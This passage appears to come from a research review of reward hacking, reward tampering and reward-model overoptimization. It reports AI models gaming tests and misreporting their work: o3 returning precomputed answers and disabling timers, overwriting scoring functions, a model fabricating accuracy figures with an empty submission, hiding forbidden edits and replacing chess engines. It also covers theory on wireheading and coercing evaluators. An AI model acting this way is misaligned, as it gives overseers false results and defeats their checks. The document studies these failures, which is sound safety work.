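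These results are evidence against the claim that optimizing a learned reward generally does harm early on, but they do not settle what happens under stronger optimization. In one simulation with mildly heavy tails, the true value was still rising at 512 samples, although by the theorem it must eventually fall back to its starting value.

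## Reward hacking as described in 2016: its causes and tampering with the reward

The Goodhart taxonomies sort failures by how a proxy relates to its goal. A year before the first of them appeared, Amodei and colleagues had sorted much the same failures by which features of a system allow them. In the fourth section of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, they again use the office-cleaning robot as their running example. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make messes to clean. They also imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow in the code that computes its reward, a bug that lets a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. The designer would call this a fault, but training would reinforce exploiting it like any other way of getting reward.

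Some cases of reward hacking were already known in June 2016. Game-playing agents had won by exploiting glitches. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit had instead designed a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues thought it was a mistake to blame each case on one designer's incompetence, and they proposed six general causes.

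### Six causes

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly. An office robot can't, because its task is to make the office clean and it has only an imperfect view of part of the office. Amodei and colleagues called this cause of reward hacking partially observed goals. Their example is the robot that closes its eyes. In principle, a designer can always write a reward based on what the robot has seen and done that is equivalent to the true objective. Such a reward would keep counting the floor as dirty if the robot had seen spilled coffee there before it shut its eyes. But a reward like this often depends on a long history, which makes it too complicated to use.

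The next cause of reward hacking is complicated systems. Longer programs have more bugs, and by the same reasoning an agent with more available strategies is more likely to have one that breaks the reward. If one strategy in 10,000 does so, an agent with 100 strategies has about a 1% chance of having one, an agent with 10,000 has a 63% chance, and an agent with 100,000 is almost certain to have one. Even a simple-looking environment can offer many strategies. In Super Mario, for example, a player can run arbitrary computer code from inside the game.

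Amodei and colleagues listed abstract rewards as one source of reward hacking. These rewards depend on concepts, such as whether the agent has met a conceptual goal. A neural network may have to learn the concept, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make the network misjudge them. The researchers wrote that a learned reward with many input dimensions may be open to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one of them.

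The item on Goodhart's law concerns a much simpler kind of reward. A designer notices that the robot ordinarily cleans more when it uses more bleach, so the designer rewards it for using bleach. The robot then uses more than it needs, or just pours bleach down the drain. In the later taxonomy this is mainly the causal kind, because bleach gets used up as a result of cleaning, and using it up doesn't by itself clean anything.

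Bleach consumption is a metric that a person chose by hand, so the closest thing in the list to a forecast about RLHF is the entry on abstract rewards. That entry names a mechanism, adversarial inputs, but its condition that some reward is pathologically high nearly restates the failure, and Amodei and colleagues did not estimate how often a policy would reach such rewards. In 2018 Leike and colleagues added that someone attacking a network can usually feed it any input, whereas an agent has to find a way to bring about the misleading observations in its environment. That restriction gives little protection to a reward model that scores text, because the policy writes the text.

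A feedback loop can distort an objective even if the agent does nothing clever. If an algorithm shows popular advertisements in larger type, an ad that happens to get a few extra clicks becomes larger, gets more clicks because it is larger, and may dominate permanently. Clicks then no longer indicate which ads are useful. Amodei and colleagues regarded feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, so two of the six causes overlap.

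The last cause, environmental embedding, is one source of the computation gap described earlier, since an agent may be able to reach the device that computes its reward and tamper with it. This is usually called wireheading. Amodei and colleagues found it especially worrying when a person gives the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They also expected wireheading to be particularly hard to prevent.

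### Three statements and the record since 2025

Section 4 contains three testable claims. The first is that reward hacking will probably become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. The second is that in simple systems it may not occur, or developers can correct it without much harm. The third is that once an agent finds an easy way to get high reward, it "won't be inclined to stop".

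Most of the evidence since 2025 comes from language models that write and run code. In these tests, a program scores the work, for instance by running the model's code and timing it, rather than a person or a reward model trained to imitate one. The results are therefore evidence about complicated systems and environmental embedding, and only indirectly about RLHF.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, described some of the best-known cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set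 of tasks, and in at least 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The RE-Bench tasks may be harder, but they also let the model read the whole scoring function, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, separated difficulty from opportunity. Thirteen models cleaned data, searched logs, reconstructed files and sped up programs, in environments that left shortcuts lying around. In one run DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was supposed to train and test a classifier, read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the classifier. The model made up plausible accuracy figures and handed in an empty file. Each task also had a hard version with more data, decoys and tighter limits but exactly the same shortcuts. These are the percentages of runs with an exploit for six of the models:

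| Model | Standard tasks | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

All thirteen models exploited more on the hard versions. Some of the increases are too small to mean anything individually, but together they show a clear pattern. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls on a hard version and 12 on a standard one, so shortcuts saved more work on the hard versions. Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, but most of the rise came at the fifth step, and the rate then levelled off. The fifth step was the first one graded on data the model could not see, so the model's inability to check its own work may have mattered more than the length of the chain.

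The prediction holds less well for agents. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks with no exploits, while o3 completed 87.9% and exploited in 11.8% of runs, so capability alone does not determine how often a model exploits. Training seems to matter a good deal, since DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then had far more reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this is strong evidence but not a clean experiment.

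Two studies from November 2026 give very different impressions of how common the behaviour is. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. Nearly every model searched for the published repair, mostly on the harder tasks and often after an honest attempt had stalled. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which did one suspicious thing on one task, and Gui judged that to be ordinary engineering. But Gui defined cheating broadly. Searching the system's folders for a newer copy of the source code counted as the most serious level, even though there was none to find.

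For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, language models read every trial and people checked each reported exploit by hand. They found exploit attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). A mid-ranked model had the highest rate, 5.3%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, argues against pooling rates from different tests or inferring an effect of scale from comparisons between models. With that caution, the evidence supports the first statement well for harder tasks but poorly as a general trend across more capable models.

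The second statement, about easy correction, fits the simple systems of its day. Later in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race. It harmed nobody, and its developers could change the reward and start again. Easy corrections still work surprisingly well on much more complex systems. When Thaman restricted file access, protected the scoring code and checked intermediate steps, the share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

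Such a correction changes the environment but may leave the policy as it was. Gui had removed every later version of the code and cut off the network before the tests began, and the models searched anyway. Amodei and colleagues had also cautioned that hacks in larger systems often go unnoticed. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an online post, describes such a case. Sakana AI released results from an agent it had built to speed up graphics-processor code, and researchers outside the company found that the supposedly faster program reused memory where the original program had left the answer.

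The claim that an agent won't stop is harder to judge. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several added instructions, such as not to cheat, and most runs still contained a plan to hack. When told that the work would help scientists with real-world research, the model still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. In METR's wider testing, o3 eventually hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. These results show that the hacking persisted across attempts, but o3 was not being trained during them. A direct test would be to train a policy until it discovered a loophole, leave the loophole open, and see whether the policy ever went back to doing the task as intended. In Gui's runs, the models gave up hacking once every route had failed. One of them tried to download the current source code, checked that the network was blocked, looked for later versions in the project's history, and then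 worked out the repair by analysis. That is compatible with the 2016 claim, which concerned agents whose hacks succeed.

### Tampering with the reward in theory

Ring and Orseau analysed wireheading mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), five years before *Concrete Problems*. They imagined a device called the delusion box that sits between an agent and its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to alter those observations. They then asked how four idealised agents would use the box.

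An agent that seeks reward will program the box to report the maximum reward, which is 1. At first it may not be sure that such a box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets 1 if the box is real. Not trying it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would do perfectly in a world without a box. The first figure is larger once

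P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 uses the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 91%, so an agent that is doing well honestly must be more certain the box exists before using it.

Agents that seek a fixed goal or try to predict their observations also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid using it constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the environment can alter the agent's code. When the box supplies constant reward, the agent has nothing to lose except the code that operates the box. Under some simplifying conditions, the ideal reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

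*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, which draws on a 2012 paper by Bill Hibbard, offers an early answer to reward tampering. It recommends defining an agent's goal over its model of the world instead of over its observations, so that faking the observations would not achieve the goal. This requires an accurate model, but an agent with an inaccurate one has the simpler problem of misjudging what its actions will do. Ordinary RLHF does not define the goal this way, because the reward model scores behaviour as it appears in a clip or a text.

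Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put tampering and ordinary mistakes into one model. Every state s has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)).

The boat circling in its lagoon fits this description, as do a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water has short-circuited its sensor, an agent that hijacks its own reward signal, and an agent that systematically misreads what a person wants. These errors always favour the same states, so they don't average out over time as random noise would.

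No agent can be sure of doing well without some assumption about how its observed rewards are corrupted. Suppose that in one world every observed reward is true, and that in another the true reward is always 1 minus the observed one. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, and took it as a reason to state exactly how observed rewards relate to true ones.

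Their second result is more troubling. An agent can do almost as badly as possible even when only a few states have false rewards, most states are fairly good, and the agent can move around freely. If ten states might be corrupt and at most two are, it can lose 0.9 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. This applies even to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. If the agent can learn about a state's reward only by being in that state, it never gets evidence against a falsely high reward.

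The problem becomes solvable when the agent can learn about a state from enough other states. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists learning from human preferences as one method that allows this. This approach helps most against faulty sensors. Everitt and colleagues noted that handling errors by the person giving the feedback probably requires different assumptions.

The gridworlds paper also tested a version of the delusion box. In one of its small simulated worlds, an agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. The researchers kept a second, hidden score for the plants that really were watered. Across several worlds where the reward and the hidden score differed, two standard learning algorithms learned to earn high reward but did poorly on the hidden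 score. This demonstrated the mechanism, though the researchers had deliberately built the bucket into the tomato world.

The bucket works the same way as the robot that closes its eyes, and researchers classified this behavior inconsistently. Amodei and colleagues had listed closing the eyes under partially observed goals, separately from tampering with the device that computes reward. The gridworlds paper called the bucket reward gaming. A year later, Leike and colleagues' agenda classified interference with the reward model's observations as reward tampering, along with interference with the feedback data, the code and the place in memory that holds the reward. The distinction between gaming and tampering was meant to guide the choice of remedy. A more accurate reward function can stop gaming, but tampering bypasses or changes the reward function, so preventing it may require more secure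 software and hardware.

Leike and colleagues called existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived". Their example was that it is possible to run code inside *Super Mario World*, which would theoretically let an agent set its own score. They thought that whether tampering would be a problem in practice might depend on how carefully developers followed good software design.

### Tampering by language models

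Within seven years language models were tampering with scoring programs unprompted. METR gives two more examples from o3. When asked to produce the same numbers as a reference program, o3 redefined what "equal" meant so that any comparison with its output was true. When asked to solve programming-contest problems, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. The online post on sophisticated hacks describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which language models had to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position.

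In Thaman's benchmark, tampering meant changing the code or state that determined the score. It was the most common kind of exploit for o3 and the second most common for o1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Across all the models, it was less common than skipping required steps (31% of exploits) or reading answers left exposed in the environment (24%). Thaman quotes one model's rationale for changing the number of iterations in a speed test, which was that this was simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm.

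Tampering succeeded where the model's code could reach the scoring code. In *OWE-Bench*, where the grader used its own clean copies of the source code and the checks, models still tried to tamper, but this never raised a score. One model edited the tool that collected its changes, to hide the ones it was not allowed to make. Isolation can also fail. In an earlier version of the tasks for *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. Leike and colleagues' doubt about tampering therefore still holds in one respect. The examples are no longer contrived, but how much tampering achieves still depends on how well the software is built.

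These cases do not test the 2016 warning about coercion, because nobody was giving reward by hand. For coercion to work, the agent must be able to affect the evaluator by some means other than doing the task well, and the evaluator's judgements must still influence training. Coding tests do not meet these conditions. A frozen reward model fails the second, because no new judgements arrive. In the 2017 experiments, the evaluators saw only short clips, so the policy had almost no way to put pressure on them. A policy that converses with its evaluators while they rate it has much more opportunity. An experiment could compare two policies that both receive online feedback, only one of which can send the evaluators messages outside the task, and look for threats or bargaining in those messages.

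### Whether a policy has to want reward

Ring and Orseau's argument assumes an agent that chooses actions to maximize reward. A system trained by reinforcement learning need not work this way, because the reward adjusts its policy from outside and the policy may contain no representation of the reward. A robot rewarded for cleaning might simply become disposed to clean, without any tendency to tamper with its reward sensor. This objection usually goes by the phrase "reward is not the optimization target", the title of a 2022 essay by the researcher Alex Turner.

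Selection for reward is enough to produce reward hacking, even if the agent doesn't know that reward exists. Suppose a robot closes its eyes in 1 episode out of 100, for no particular reason, and this earns more reward than cleaning. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of closing its eyes, relative to cleaning, by 1.105. After 46 rounds the robot closes its eyes half the time, and after 92 rounds it does so 99% of the time. METR makes the same argument about language models, saying that reinforcement learning finds and reinforces whatever scores well, and hacking scores well. The boat in the lagoon is a real example. METR points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

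By the same reasoning, the third of the 2016 statements holds even if the agent has no "inclination" to continue. Once a hack earns more than the alternatives, each further round of training makes the agent more likely to use it.

But selection can reinforce only what the policy has already tried. If tampering takes four particular steps and a policy has a 1% chance of taking each, it will complete all four about once in 100 million attempts. An agent that wanted reward and understood its situation could plan the four steps without ever having completed them. The objection is therefore weak against simple hacks like closing one's eyes, and stronger against the kind of tampering that Ring and Orseau described, in which an agent works out that a delusion box exists and decides to use it.

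This distinction is less clear for language models because they start training already knowing a lot about software, so a multi-step hack may be quite likely on the first attempt. Many also reason explicitly about the grader. Where Thaman could read a model's reasoning, the model gave a rationale for 72% of exploits, usually efficiency or lack of time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to copy the answer followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

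None of this shows that the models want reward. They receive none during an evaluation, and METR thinks they learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks. Gui calls it a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answers. On either account, training could have selected for the habit without the model wanting reward. But one of Gui's traces is hard to classify. In it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that people who build benchmarks often copy a whole project and roll it back to an earlier date, and that the finished repair might therefore still be on the disk. It searched the project's history, then its raw storage, the network and the rest of the file system, and found nothing.

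## Exploiting errors in a learned reward model

Unlike the scoring programs in the coding tests, a reward model is a trained network. The researchers who first used such networks found that if a policy trains long enough against a reward model that no longer changes, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true performance falls. Nobody stated this as a law in 2017 or 2018, but it emerges from two sets of experiments, mostly on video games, and from the research agenda that drew on them. It is still the most precise of the early claims because it specifies when the failure occurs and how two measurable quantities should change.

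### Why the two quantities should part

Leike and colleagues noted that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only for inputs like the ones they learned from. But a reward model should also be accurate about behaviour the policy has never tried, so that training can steer the policy toward good new behaviour and away from bad. In 2018 they did not know of a principled way to achieve this.

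Training makes the difficulty worse because the comparisons cover an earlier policy's behaviour, and every update can move the policy further from it. The reward model's errors about unfamiliar behaviour then have unequal effects. If the model underrates a behaviour, the policy does less of it and misses an opportunity, but if the model overrates one, the policy does more of it, so an error about something rare becomes an error about most of what the policy does.

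*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. Before training, the model gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. The third answer scores 1 on this feature and the other two score 0, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. If training maximizes the reward minus the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used, the trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to ρ·exp(r/β), where ρ is the answer's original probability and r its reward. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

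| β | Share of the rare answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly. Light training improves the answers, but heavy training leaves them much worse than they were at the start.

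The fall in true quality also requires the overrated behaviour to be worse than the behaviour it replaces. If the rare answer had a true quality of 0.9, the reward model would still overrate it, but true quality would rise throughout. An inaccurate reward model and a policy that exploits its errors are therefore enough to produce a gap between predicted and true reward, but not necessarily a decline in true reward.

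### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested their 2017 method by removing one component at a time. In one version, the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. This version did poorly, and on Pong it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

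They explained that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, a player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent. An untrained player misses nearly every ball, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A reward model could learn from them that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good.

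An endless volley is still better than an untrained player's heavy defeat. The Pong agent improved and then got stuck pursuing only part of the goal, which supports the explanation but does not show that its true performance fell.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, did observe a fall in game score. They trained agents on nine Atari games, first to imitate an expert's play and then on up to 6,800 comparisons collected during training. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch for 50 million steps. In none of the nine games did the new agent do significantly better than agents whose reward model had developed alongside them, although a finished reward model should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse,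 because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score plummeted.

Some of the evidence is thin. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the divergence for one run per game, and they reported no such collapse in the other six games. Someone who takes the claim as universal could say that those six runs weren't "long enough" for the decline to appear, but then no finite experiment could count against the claim. It is more useful as a claim about certain conditions, and the three failures give some idea of what those are.

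Whether an agent can exploit a reward model depends partly on how precisely the model times its rewards. The comparisons covered clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, and showed which clip was better but not which moment made it so. Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted and true reward matched better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents could exploit this imprecise timing in some games. For example, if a game gives 100 points for opening a door, the reward model might start giving reward as the agent approaches. The total is about right for an agent that walks up and opens the door, but an agent that steps back and forth in front of it can collect the early reward indefinitely.

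Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100, and the label is the same both times. To learn the difference, the reward model needs other comparisons that happen to link the 11-point and 100-point clips. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs contain none, so even fewer labels are informative.

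### Why the labels were synthetic

A program, rather than people, made most of the comparisons in these experiments, preferring whichever clip had the higher game score. The frozen reward models came from the best of several runs, and only the setting with these synthetic labels had more than one run. Christiano and colleagues also used synthetic labels when they removed the later comparisons.

Synthetic labels make these failures easier to interpret. Ibarz and colleagues listed four reasons an agent trained on human comparisons might get a low game score. The reward model may fail to fit the data, the agent may fail to maximize the predicted reward, the evaluator may mislabel clips, or the evaluator may want something other than a high score. Synthetic labels rule out the last two. The frozen-model agents raised the predicted reward very effectively, which rules out the second. In the terms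 used earlier, the judgement gap was zero and the entire failure lay in the model gap. More careful or honest evaluators would not have prevented it, although different or additional comparisons might have.

Ibarz and colleagues had also run the usual check on the reward models, comparing predicted with true reward on the play of successfully trained agents, and found reasonable agreement in most games. A reward model can therefore pass a test on the behaviour of the policy it was trained alongside and still fail with a new policy that learns differently.

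Their runs with human evaluators failed in other ways, some of which came from the evaluators' own preferences, which even a perfect reward model would have learned. People mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons, which made little difference except in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game the evaluator also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the evaluator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

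### From two experiments to a research agenda

Jan Leike and Shane Legg worked on both the nine-game study and the 2018 agenda. The agenda reproduces one of the study's plots of predicted reward rising as the score collapses, and it lists five challenges in using reward models on harder tasks.

- Amount of feedback. With unlimited data of the right kind, even a lookup table could represent the correct reward. The practical question is whether a reward model can become accurate enough on a number of labels that someone can afford.
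- Feedback distribution. The reward model has to judge behaviour unlike the behaviour in its training data. Leike and colleagues considered this more serious for the reward model than for the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is still sound.
- Reward hacking, which includes both gaming and tampering. Part of the difficulty is telling a loophole from a brilliant solution. Their example of the latter was a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour.
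- Unacceptable outcomes. A simulated agent can fail and start again, but a cooking robot must never use a poisonous ingredient, even once, so it has to learn about some dangers without experiencing them.
- The reward-result gap. The reward model may be right and the policy may still behave as if it had a different objective, for example because it explored too little or training stalled.

Exploiting a frozen reward model combines the second challenge with the third. Leike and colleagues considered it one of the biggest open questions whether better reward models can stop reward gaming in practice, and called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

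They immediately added that researchers had avoided the problem in several cases, in gridworlds, Atari games and simulated robotics. The agenda thus cites the Atari experiments both as an example of gaming and as evidence that developers can avoid it. The two uses are consistent because the successful agents received new comparisons throughout training and the failed ones did not. But in all these tasks, researchers could check a true score to find out whether gaming had occurred, and the agenda was meant for tasks that have no such score.

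Leike and colleagues wrote that higher agent performance could make surprising, unintended behaviour more likely, or could improve alignment because a competent agent is better at avoiding unsafe states. This was reasonable in 2018, but hardly any result could contradict it. Their notion of performance was also broad, including the choice of algorithm, the size of the network and the number of training steps. Later experiments showed that these do not all have the same effect.

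### A test with human evaluators

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested the claim in 2020 on language, with human evaluators. The researchers trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty β so that some policies moved much further from the original model than others. They measured this distance as the KL divergence, the average of ln(π/ρ) over the policy's own outputs. Evaluators then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

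With light optimization, the evaluators liked the summaries better. With more optimization, their preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. This matches the full pattern of the early claim, in a task and a kind of network quite different from those in the Atari experiments.

The most heavily optimized policy whose text the researchers published had a KL divergence of 250 from the original model, which means a typical summary it wrote was more than 10^108 times likelier under the policy than under the original model. Its summaries usually conveyed the gist of the post, but they followed nearly the same template even for very different posts. In this template, someone "stubbornly postponees" something, three question marks follow, the delay is "negatively effecting" several areas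 of life, and the summary ends with a plea for help.

The begging may have come from an error that the researchers measured separately. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about 66% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the original about 75% of the time. Both also favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

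Routine accuracy checks gave little warning of this. The larger reward model agreed with evaluators 70% of the time on summaries from an untrained 6.7-billion-parameter policy, and 62% on summaries from a moderately trained policy of the same size. Agreement between evaluators also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the reward model's drop may reflect harder comparisons rather than the loss of accuracy one would expect as the policy moves away from the training data.

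The learned reward models held up better than ROUGE, an older formula that scores a summary by its overlap in wording with a reference summary. Both ROUGE and a frozen reward model have errors to exploit, but when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked earlier and at a considerably lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models.

### The overoptimization curve

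Human judgements are too expensive to collect in the numbers needed to measure this decline accurately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human evaluators with an oracle, as in the Atari experiments. The oracle, or gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao et al. trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold model's scores for the policies' answers.

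Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the original policy. The gain in gold score followed one formula when they picked the best of n answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors lower it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best of n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best of n, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

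With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.90, the best of about 1,400 gains a peak of 1.25, and the best of 60,000 still gains 1.16. The decline is small because the KL divergence for best of n, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n, grows so slowly that even an enormous number of samples takes the policy only a little past the peak. This helps explain why Gui and colleagues, whose tests stopped at 256 answers, found so few failures among top-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts where the last one ended. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

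Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still fit. They predicted this result in advance, but not until 2022. The 2017 and 2018 papers don't give the shape of the curve or imply that it would be smooth. The Atari plots might equally have suggested that an agent does well until it finds a loophole and then collapses.

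The finding about the reward model's size was also new. Leike and colleagues had asked whether a reward model would have enough capacity, which implies that a larger one is safer, but not how much safer. Gao and colleagues found that α and β for best of n changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, and larger reward models helped by lowering β. Gao and colleagues attributed β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern fails outside the range where the model learned it, so they interpreted the decline in β as a steady gain in robustness.

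The size of the policy made little difference, though a larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold score was nearly the same. This result does not fit well with either possibility that Leike and colleagues had mentioned, more surprises or better alignment. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that two sizes were not many. They also thought neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could.

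The penalty on KL divergence allowed a higher predicted reward at a given distance but no higher gold score, so it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Their design leaves out the judgement gap, since the gold model is right by definition. One of their published examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows this limitation. Among 10 answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters scored a sponge highest, which is correct. Among 100 it scored a tornado highest, and among 30,000 a pothole. The gold model scored the tornado well below the sponge, but it scored the pothole a little above the sponge. The curves show how far a small model's scores depart from a larger model's, and only indirectly how far either model's scores depart from a sensible person's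 judgement.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that adjust the policy directly from comparisons. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for the formula's logarithmic term.

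### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons improved gold scores, but they could not find a simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

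Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed the missing formula. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, so it carries no information about the rest. The best of m normally distributed values lies at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, so no method can gain much more than that from the comparisons, however cleverly it uses them. The distance the policy is allowed to move imposes a limit of the same form. Together they give

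gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even in the most favourable case, with p = 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and, for each, found the number of samples at which the gold score peaked. For the smallest reward model, the peak score followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. ln M fit nearly as well, at 0.990, and the two fits differed clearly only for the larger reward models. The result also held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels,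 though the fit was looser.

If this is right, K should grow with ln M. For best of n, K is roughly ln n − 1, so the number of answers that a developer can usefully choose from grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theory is very simplified because it treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, while a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and left that and human preferences to future work.

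### A fall, or only a plateau

Later authors often treat the decline as part of the definition. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines overoptimization as the proxy score continuing to improve while actual quality stops improving and eventually gets worse. Some recent experiments fit this definition, including those in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained models on rewards based on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and tested them on questions outside the training set. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

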